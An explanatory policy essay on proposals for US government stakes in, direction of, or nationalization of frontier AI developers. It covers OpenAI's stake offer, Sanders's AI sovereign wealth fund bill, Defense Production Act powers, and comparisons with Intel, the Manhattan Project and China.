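The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing, and it had discussed a stake of 1 to 5 percent with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18. The reported terms leave unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights.

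When the news broke, the White House was still deciding how widely OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favor. That may partly explain the offer, but OpenAI had published its proposal for a public wealth fund in April, two months before the dispute over GPT-5.6.

The legal route is unclear, though Axios expects that a deal would need an act of Congress. Anthropic has not followed OpenAI's example, and *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that the company had not discussed a government stake with the White House. President Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalize the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as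 Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The proposal was still an idea when TIME published the interview on October 1.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18. Under the bill, a covered company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of its stock. The company would receive no money for these shares. The American Action Forum, a policy group critical of the plan, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the government. An investor who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

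The government's stake would also stay at half, because the company would have to issue one share to the fund for every share it sold to investors or paid to employees. To raise money by selling 10 shares, it would have to create 20. This would make it more expensive for developers to raise the large sums they need from investors to train new models.

The tax would extend far beyond frontier developers, to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, chips, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business. Google, for instance, would have to split its AI work from much of the rest of the company.

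A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two chambers, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would also place as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. Both the commission and its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so the directors would have to choose between them when they conflict. For example, a cautious release might serve public safety but hurt solvency.

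The bill would give a government fund half of each class of stock, which is enough to block a proposal that needs a majority of that class but not enough to pass one. At Anthropic, the fund would receive a second Class F share, which would end the co-founders' control, and a second Class T share, the class that elects most of the board. If those classes kept their present powers, the fund and Anthropic's trust would have to agree on most of the directors, and the bill does not provide for a deadlock.

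Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but another clause may prevent this. It bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. If the commission slowed only one developer, the others would gain customers, but slowing all of them at once might break the rule. A law that applied equally to every developer would avoid both problems.

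BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and, as of August, no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like the other AI bills, it will lapse in January. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Altman, who met Sanders in June, was "not enthusiastic," Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*.

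### What each citizen might receive

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5 percent stake is worth $42.6 billion. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values the larger fund in his bill at $7 trillion and promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The table divides each stake among 340 million people and shows yearly payouts at 5 percent of the fund's value, the rate in Sanders's bill, and at 1 percent. The middle row uses Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from May.

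| Stake | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5 percent | Yearly payment at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | $1 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $908.5 billion | $2,672 | $134 | $27 |
| Sanders's whole fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 | $206 |

Most of Sanders's $1,000 would come from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. A 50 percent stake in each makes up only about 13 percent of the $7 trillion in total, and much of the rest would have to come from businesses that supply chips and data centers.

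The 5 percent rate is also optimistic. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares. To pay out 5 percent a year, the companies would together have to distribute $700 billion in dividends, half of it to the fund, and many of them make no profit. The 1 percent column is closer to what a growing company might pay, and some would pay nothing for years. The commission could press its companies for larger dividends, but that would leave them less to spend on research and safety.

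Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But the fund would lose half of whatever the companies lost, and citizens who had come to rely on its payments would be affected.

### The precedents

Sanders and OpenAI's Chris Lehane both point to Alaska, which for decades has paid residents a dividend from a fund built on the state's oil revenue. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so even an established fund pays an uneven income. Alaska's fund doesn't give residents a vote in the oil companies, so it is a precedent only for the income half of Sanders's plan.

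The comparison also depends on who owns the resource. Alaska collected revenue from oil on public land. Sanders's bill declares AI a public resource too, because developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a good argument for paying people something, but a weaker one for giving the public half of a chipmaker, whose value depends much less on that material. A fund limited to AI shares would also be riskier than Alaska's, which has invested its oil money in many kinds of assets.

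The US stake in the chipmaker Intel is a closer precedent for how Trump might proceed. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. The government paid with money that Congress had set aside for grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, making the stake worth about $44 billion. Trump has since put the gain at about $60 billion.

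In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that taxpayers gain nothing in practice from shares the government does not intend to sell. Intel cut about 15 percent of its workforce after its deal with the government, although job creation was one of the aims of the CHIPS Act. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit argue that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a public company. The council counts 30 such investments, worth $26.7 billion, which were not made under any single law.

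The government's stake in Intel is an imperfect precedent for one in OpenAI. The government wanted an American alternative to Taiwanese chip factories, but the United States already has several leading AI developers. The government also had grant money to exchange for Intel's shares, and it has no equivalent fund for AI models.

India may offer an example of such an exchange in AI. Its government's IndiaAI Mission gives domestic developers money and computing power. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, by Kalash (2026) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, cites reports that the government could take a small stake in one of these developers, Sarvam AI, in return. The paper does not specify the stake's size or terms, so the case is more useful for illustrating the principle that a company that builds its models with public resources owes the public part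 of their value than for showing how such an arrangement would work. The principle applies less easily to OpenAI, which relies mostly on private money.

Public investors in other countries have sometimes gained influence over companies as well as a financial return. Chinese government funds, for example, often receive certain decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also reports that Britain opened a £500 million venture fund for domestic AI companies in 2026.

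### Lehane's public-private hybrid

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has suggested going beyond public shareholding. He told Axios that AI companies need contracts and light regulation from government, and government needs their AI systems. He thinks the two depend on each other so much that managing the relationship might require a new public-private hybrid.

The diagnosis is sound, as the Pentagon's difficulty in trying to stop using Claude showed. But Axios describes the hybrid in one sentence and doesn't say who would own it, who would vote, or whether it could stop a release. It could be a jointly owned company, a standing committee or a new kind of agency. The details matter because Lehane lists light regulation among the things companies need. A hybrid that guaranteed light regulation would settle the most important question in the developers' favor before anyone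 had designed the institution.

### When the shareholder is also the regulator

Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firm barriers separate the roles. The conflict is clearest between the roles of shareholder and regulator. If blocking a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, more than 400 times CAISI's annual budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion if its holdings fell by a tenth.

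A government that owned shares in only one AI developer would have a reason to favor it. The government already profits through taxes when companies do well, but taxes may create less of this bias, because if regulators block one developer's model, its customers may turn to a rival, whose tax payments then rise. Including other developers, as OpenAI wants, would reduce the bias from shareholding, but the government would then gain whenever the whole industry became more profitable.

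Higher profits are not always good for the public. If two developers merged, for example, their customers would have less choice and the merged company could charge more. A competition authority should be suspicious of that deal, while a government with shares in both developers would expect its shares to rise in value.

The conflict between a government's roles as shareholder and customer depends on the size of its stake. A government with 5 percent of a developer would recover at most 5 cents of each dollar it overpaid for a model, so it would still want a low price. With half the shares, it could recover up to 50 cents. Even a small stake could tempt officials to steer contracts to the company to support its share price.

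The Intel case suggests that governments are tempted to favor companies they partly own. Mallaby describes a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel for their chips. Lutnick's department also runs CAISI and controls AI exports. If it held shares in OpenAI too, the official who could take a competitor's model off the market would have a stake in OpenAI's sales.

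### Kalash's separate fund

Kalash would put any public shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate, buy or use AI, and would cap or suspend the fund's votes. The fund would appoint either no company directors or independent ones with a narrow financial mandate. The company would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no preference in contracts. Content and safety rules would come from general laws, enforced by regulators and courts.

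This remedy would work well against direct interference. A president who wanted a model to favor the government's opinions could not use the fund's shares to demand this, because the shares would carry few or no votes. CAISI's evaluators would not report to anyone responsible for the value of the shares. Public tenders would make it harder to reward OpenAI with an undeserved contract.

A passive fund works less well against informal pressure. Lutnick could telephone Intel's potential customers without voting any Intel shares, so a passive fund would not have stopped him. Congress would also have to forbid officials from promoting companies in the fund and require them to disclose such calls. Citizens could apply pressure too. If millions of families could see AI shares in their children's Trump accounts, a regulator who blocked a model's release would be lowering their balances.

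Sanders would object that a passive fund gives up the main benefit of public ownership. He wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful projects, and a shareholder without votes cannot do that. His bill's protections include public records of the commission's votes and a five-year ban on former commissioners working for AI companies, but commissioners would still have to protect the solvency of companies whose products they might need to stop. A regulator that owns no shares can veto dangerous models with less conflict of interest. Kalash's plan is the better way to share income, if Congress creates the regulator separately.

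Kalash would also ask for benefits other than money, such as cheap computing power for universities. When the government supports a company, it could negotiate a duty for the company to keep critical public services running. That would address the Pentagon's fear of suddenly losing a model, and the government could secure this duty by contract without taking shares.

### A bailout or a share of the gains

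Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer." OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. That projection may prove too low, since The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A donated stake is not in itself a bailout, because no public money goes to the company, but it could lead investors to expect government help later. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to signal to investors that the government will be on OpenAI's side and help it win contracts. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, is less sure, because OpenAI has had plenty of access to capital. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, argues that government stakes change how investors judge the risk of loss. If lenders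 expect a rescue, they will accept more risk, and taxpayers may have to pay for the rescue.

Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's assets to rescue a failing company, and Kalash would rule out automatic rescues. Neither rule could stop a later Congress from funding a rescue in a crisis, which would be more likely if the military and hospitals depended on the company's models. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took about 92 percent of the insurer AIG and 60 percent of General Motors, then sold both stakes within about five years. A government that already owned shares in a company would find it harder to let that company fail.

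Supporters reply that the greater danger is leaving most people with nothing. Mallaby notes that the richest 1 percent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half owns about 2.5 percent. If AI replaces human labor, income will move from workers to the owners of the machines, and people without shares will miss out. Public shares would also let citizens gain from a company's rising value before it makes any taxable profit.

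This is a strong argument for sharing the gains but a weaker one for OpenAI's offer. Six dollars a year would not help someone who had lost a job. A tax could raise more and would not give the government an interest in one company's share price. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested paying for long-term income support through taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Former White House adviser David Sacks warned in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion." His warning applies more strongly to the shareholder votes in Sanders's bill than to a passive fund.

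### The disputed release with a public shareholder

In the disputed-release case, a non-voting 5 percent stake would give the security agency no new way to stop the launch. The stake could still affect the outcome, because if the agency asked the commerce secretary for an order to protect the hospitals and power companies, the secretary would know that the order might reduce the value of the government's shares. Kalash's fund would have to stay out of the dispute and leave the decision to a regulator.

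Under Sanders's bill, the fund's directors could call for a board vote within the two weeks. They could show the other directors the agency's demonstration but could not share the intercepted messages, even if they had clearances themselves, so the others might have to vote without seeing that evidence. If the board split evenly, a motion to delay would normally fail and the chief executive's launch date would stand.

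If the board voted for a delay, the other shareholders would have little chance of challenging it in court, because the bill protects board decisions from claims that they put public safety ahead of profit. A needless delay that reduced the developer's value by $1 billion would cost the public fund $500 million, compared with $50 million if it held a 5 percent stake. Whatever the size of its stake, the fund would pay the hospitals nothing extra if the launch went ahead and intruders attacked them.

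## Government direction and nationalization

Shareholders, public or private, have to win votes to change what a developer does. Governments can also give a developer orders and, if those fail, can try to take over the company. The table lists the main measures from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | What the government gains | Example or legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Reports on training, tests and computing | President Biden's 2023 AI order, since rescinded |
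| Priority order | The same service as other customers, but sooner | Defense Production Act |
| Control of release | A say over when a model goes on sale, and to whom | The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Compelled contract | A product or service on the government's terms | Defense Production Act, largely untested for this purpose |
| Control of management | Board seats, or the power to replace executives | Conditions attached to a financial rescue |
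| Ownership | Every decision, and every cost | An act of Congress, with compensation |

Only the measure in the last row is nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership and control. The other measures do not change who owns the company, but a developer subject to several of them at once might have few important decisions left to make.

### Soft nationalization

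In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called growing government control over a company through many policy tools, without ownership, "soft nationalization". They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted that the US government would soon merge the frontier developers into one state project. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into AI, some developers belonged to the world's largest companies, and the government could get most of what it wanted without buying any of them.

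They expected officials to add controls gradually as worries about national security grew. They listed 13 sets of tools, including limits on customers, security rules for staff, supervision of daily work and buying shares. The mix would depend on the threat. If foreign governments began hiring away American researchers, a light response might be enough. If a startup's model could design viruses as weapons, the government might take over that startup and ban similar research everywhere else.

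One objection is that this treats AI as a normal industry. Officials who believed a company was about to build something more powerful than the state would probably not let share prices or lawsuits stop them. Cheng and Katzke answer that owning a developer is different from controlling it. A government worried about weapons and cyberattacks can control those uses and leave the rest of the business alone.

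So far, events have mostly matched Cheng and Katzke's predictions. In 2026 the US government used contracts, export controls and informal requests to influence developers, without taking over any of them. But Cheng and Katzke also expected Washington to avoid slowing American research unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too. The June order shut Anthropic's own foreign employees out of the company's newest models, with no such agreement in place.

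### Stages and triggers

In June 2026, just after that order, The Cairo Review predicted a "staged escalation" in the United States. The first stage is visibility, in which developers report on their models, computing and incidents. The second is conditional permission, in which officials have a say in risky releases and in who may use them. In the third, operational integration, developers do classified work, the military comes to depend on them, and the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis occurs.

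The stages describe what has happened better than they describe the order in which it happened. Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, two years before the government first restricted a model's release. At the federal level, visibility, supposedly the first stage, still depends largely on voluntary agreements. The United States therefore has part of the third stage without having completed the first, and its military relies on models that the government has no right under federal law to inspect before release.

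The Cairo Review also names four triggers that could push Washington further:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

At least two of these had arguably occurred by the fall of 2026. OpenAI rated Astra at the top of its own scale for hacking ability, and the government reviewed the model and let it go on sale. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need months to replace it, but it excluded the supplier instead of securing its own access. Neither event obviously brought a takeover closer, and in September Trump said he would not nationalize the leading developers. The essay's more cautious prediction, that Washington would prefer indirect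 control for as long as possible, has been more accurate than its list of triggers.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

If the president wanted to direct a developer, the most likely tool would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving titles. Title I covers orders to companies. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the information-gathering power that Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on training and safety tests. Even this requirement drew criticism from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, which argued that it stretched a law about producing and acquiring physical goods.

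In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein explains that Title I of the act contains two powers of very different strength. The first lets the government require a company to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Officials use this power regularly, including for software. If they applied it to an AI developer, the developer would have to process the government's requests to a model first, but the government would get the same model as everyone else.

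The second power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian buyers. The government has barely used the allocation power since, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

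According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips and data centers could meet that test. A model is harder to call scarce, because a developer can copy it at almost no cost, and the computing needed to run it limits its use.

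Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but let most of it lapse in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Its main powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate's text for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

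### Changing the terms or changing the model

Hegseth's February threat to use the Act against Anthropic could have meant either of two demands, and the legal arguments about them differ.

The milder demand was for the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same Claude on different terms, and that the allocation power covers terms. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, so the government was asking for something Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone. A federal regulation lets companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, or from buyers who refuse their regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government.

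A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing would be much harder to defend. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that if Congress wanted companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make, the law should say so clearly. Some agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could point out that its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when presidents claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly on that ground.

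The closest precedent Rozenshtein identifies is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The precedent gives Anthropic only limited help, because the FBI was relying on a procedural law that fills gaps in other statutes, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion. Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its refusals might force the company to express values it rejects, though the courts have not settled that question.

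In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, also raises a practical difficulty. The government could not write a clear specification for the retrained model. It would want the same intelligence with fewer refusals, but researchers do not fully understand how the two are related. If a court ordered Anthropic to try and the attempt failed, the court would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had made an honest effort.

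None of this came before a judge. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen the supply-chain risk designation. The two measures contradicted each other, since the designation treated Claude as too risky to buy and the threat treated it as too important to do without.

A threat can work without a court ruling if the company is frightened enough, but it can also erode support for the law it relies on. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies in this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* adds that later presidents would inherit the precedent. During the war in Ukraine, a Pentagon official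 had to plead with Elon Musk for time to negotiate a contract to keep Starlink satellite service running there. An administration that had just seen its predecessor force a technology company to supply what it wanted might do the same instead of pleading.

### Priority access to computing

Dean Ball would use the Act for what it already does well, which is giving government orders priority. He argues that if SpaceX refused to build rockets for a military need, the president should use Title I to put the government first in line for the company's commercial launches, not seize the company. The government could get computing power the same way in an emergency, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of a March interview. A related provision in the AI plan that Ball drafted for the administration in 2025 directed the Pentagon to agree in advance with the largest cloud companies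 on how it would obtain their computing in a national emergency.

The Defense Production Act is far better suited to computing than to a model's behavior, because computing is scarce and an order can specify exactly what the supplier must deliver, such as 10,000 chips for a month. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) had already argued that a president could use the Act to buy AI chips ahead of other customers. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests keeping the stronger allocation power for emergencies, which is close to Ball's view.

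Giving the government priority would make other customers wait. An order to Amazon or Microsoft could interrupt a developer's training run or a hospital's software. The government would also need a model to run on the chips. If the developer of the best model objected to the intended use, officials would again have to rely on a disputed use of Title I.

The proposal also depends on what counts as an emergency, which the Act now leaves largely to the president. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and would extend the current Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no version as of August. The limit would not be very strict, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, but a president would at least have to declare one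 publicly before threatening a company over its contract terms.

### The price of taking a company

None of the Act's current titles lets a president simply take ownership of a developer. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could nationalize frontier AI, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation," which courts normally measure by the property's market value.

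Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their most recent private valuations would cost about $1.8 trillion, nearly twice what the government spends on defense in a year. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are parts of larger companies and have no share price of their own, so their owners would have ample room to dispute their value in court.

The government might also owe compensation for taking less than a whole company. The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the same clause, so an order to hand over a model's weights or training methods could require compensation. An order that only delayed a release probably would not, because courts seldom compensate companies for the cost of regulation.

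A government could reduce the price of gaining control of a developer by waiting until it is in financial trouble, or by causing that trouble. jhallard describes how investigations and threats of nationalization might frighten investors until a developer needed a rescue. Officials could then ask for seats on its board. This would cost less than buying the company, and officials would not need a vote in Congress until the rescue.

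### The case for public ownership

The most complete case for government ownership comes from two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who want to nationalize parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their case before arguing against it. Baig and Annett argue that states control nuclear technology because it can produce both energy and weapons, and that AI carries a similar double risk. They also fear that a few companies will turn economic dominance into political power. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because publicly funded research made today's models possible.

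The fairness argument supports a dividend or a tax at least as well as it supports state ownership. The argument about power is stronger, because a tax leaves the same executives in charge. But nationalization would transfer their power to officials who already have a good deal of it. On safety, a state owner would have one real advantage over a regulator, because it could see and stop work inside the company before there was a model to release.

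In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing developers only after a financial collapse. They note that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors gave up on the companies, the government would split each into a public research institution and a publicly controlled utility. The research institutions, similar to the national laboratories, would develop the models, and the utilities would run the computing and charge regulated prices.

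Waiting for a collapse before nationalizing would solve much of the problem of compensating owners, since a failed company has a low market value. But the plan would then depend on a collapse that may not happen. Anthropic has large cash reserves and OpenAI has heavy losses, so even if one of them failed, the other might not. The government would then own a weakened laboratory and compete with a stronger private one for staff. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, and many of the best employees probably would leave.

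In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the public should take frontier AI from the few very rich men who control it, without waiting for a collapse and without paying them. He sees their control of a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction as a question of sovereignty. He calls the Defense Production Act a possible "lever of victory," but the Act lets the government direct companies without transferring their ownership. Confiscation without payment would also violate the Fifth Amendment. However, someone who accepts his argument about sovereignty could support the same takeover with compensation, as France paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s.

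Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has remarked in passing that a government project might be a better way to build advanced AI, though without explaining how such a project would work.

### What a state owner could lose

A government that seized a frontier AI developer would get less of what made it valuable than if it seized a steel mill. It would get the buildings, the chips and the current models, which would soon be out of date, but it could not legally force the staff to stay or work late. jhallard argues that the ability to make the next model lies largely in the experience and habits of the staff, who have often learned things they could not write down.

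jhallard imagines how government direction could go wrong, starting with a government that forces a developer to remove a model's refusals. The developer complies, but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers resign, and those who remain lose time reorganizing the teams. Investors notice, fundraising becomes harder, and the government responds with guarantees and new reporting rules. Classified work then divides the staff by security clearance. In the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

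In jhallard's thought experiment, a public fight with the executive branch frightens investors. Anthropic had such a fight early in 2026, and investors still gave it a record valuation in May. They may have judged that the courts would protect the company, or that its growth mattered more. A seizure would be a much harsher test of their confidence, but political trouble does not always start the spiral jhallard describes.

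The argument about staff is more convincing, although it may not last. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026, which suggests that a government could not quickly hire a working team either. But jhallard concedes that developers are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory run by 15 executives and a large number of AI systems would be much easier to coerce than one that needs 200 irreplaceable people, since governments have long experience of pressuring executives. Seizure would then do less damage to the work, and the government would face fewer employees who could refuse its orders.

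That makes the danger of concentrated power more serious over time. Ball thinks government ownership of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would "almost certainly" end in tyranny, because the technology would be useful to people in every part of their lives. "Almost certainly" is too strong for a situation that has never existed, but a president who owned the best models would control a tool for surveillance, persuasion and military planning, and would no longer need a company's permission to use it.

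The more familiar objection is that government control would slow AI development. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, while officials who own AI systems would have to choose in advance. He applies this argument to minority stakes as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Khanna agrees that state laboratories would probably be slower and less capable, but concedes that they might be safer. People who think frontier AI is moving too fast might consider that a good tradeoff, provided foreign developers did not take the lead.

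Softer controls can also deprive a developer of revenue and investment. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a model earns most of its profit in the first few months, before competitors match it, so each week of official delay costs a great deal. Investors are also paying for data centers on the assumption that they will serve the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve 100 approved companies.

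Ball argues that other countries trust American AI companies more than Chinese ones because they regard Chinese companies as assets of the state. The United States would lose that advantage if it took over its own developers. The Cairo Review expects even the Fable 5 restrictions to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since the US government cannot switch them off. Taking control of developers to keep powerful AI out of foreign hands could therefore send foreign customers to Chinese developers.

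### The Manhattan Project comparison

Officials who want a larger role for the state often refer to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a similar program for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

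Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and the head of a frontier developer can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a nuclear launch, though, releasing a model does its harm later, when some of the model's many users turn it to malicious ends. There is also no nuclear equivalent of releasing a powerful tool to the public and letting people improve it.

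This comparison gives little support to nationalization. If the danger is that one person decides, moving the decision from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to the president does not remove that danger. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent any single executive or official from approving a dangerous release.

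The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to organizing AI development. It had one customer and a fairly clear goal, and the government was in charge before there was an industry to disrupt. Frontier models already have hundreds of millions of users, and developers disagree about what to build next. Khanna adds that inspectors can guard uranium because it is physical, but the knowledge behind AI has already spread to universities, open-source projects and other countries. The comparison works better for chips and data centers, which are physical and expensive, than for models.

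Ball draws a different lesson from nuclear history, which is that government control worked for weapons, but nuclear energy did not develop as well under it because one regulator could hold back the whole industry. Most uses of AI are more like electricity than like bombs, so the history of nuclear energy may matter more.

### How China steers private laboratories

The Chinese government probably has the power to take over the country's AI companies overnight, as Americans often assume, but according to The Cairo Review it has little reason to do so because it can already influence them in many other ways. Developers have to file and register their models with the authorities. Officials can also use cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal instructions, and the ruling party has its own channels into companies.

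The state also gains influence through computing. It encourages state-owned companies to build large computing centers and work with private developers, and its current five-year plan covers model evaluation, government purchases and leasing of computing, and a national system for monitoring and distributing capacity. A private laboratory that needs chips and customers has good reason to follow the plan, even though its founders still own it. The essay calls this "state steering" and compares it to an exoskeleton built around the industry.

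Seizing these companies could destroy what the state wants from them. Their best engineers can move to other firms or countries, and their models improve through contact with commercial customers and foreign developers. A nationalized laboratory might get priority access to state computing and still fall behind if its researchers left or its managers spent their time reporting to officials. Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize pay, mobility and support for private firms, which suggests that the Chinese government recognizes this risk. This is much the same as jhallard's argument about the United States.

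Beijing might act more harshly if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious political or security incident, or if a war over Taiwan began. Even then, The Cairo Review predicts tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions before any change of ownership. It also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA.

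China therefore has options between leaving developers alone and owning them. But a company has little protection if an official's instruction is mistaken or political. American developers can sue, as Anthropic did, and have some chance of winning. According to the essay, the two countries face opposite risks: China may add so many controls that its laboratories slow down, while the United States may leave its own alone until a crisis and then improvise.

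### The disputed release under government direction

Suppose the security agency asked the president to use the Defense Production Act before the new model's launch. A priority order could give the government immediate use of the model, perhaps to search for weaknesses in the networks of hospitals and power companies. Stopping sales to everyone else would be harder, because Title I mainly makes companies supply goods and services. The president might claim that the power to allocate services includes the power to withhold them from other customers. The developer would reply that its model is not scarce, and a court might have to decide only days before the launch.

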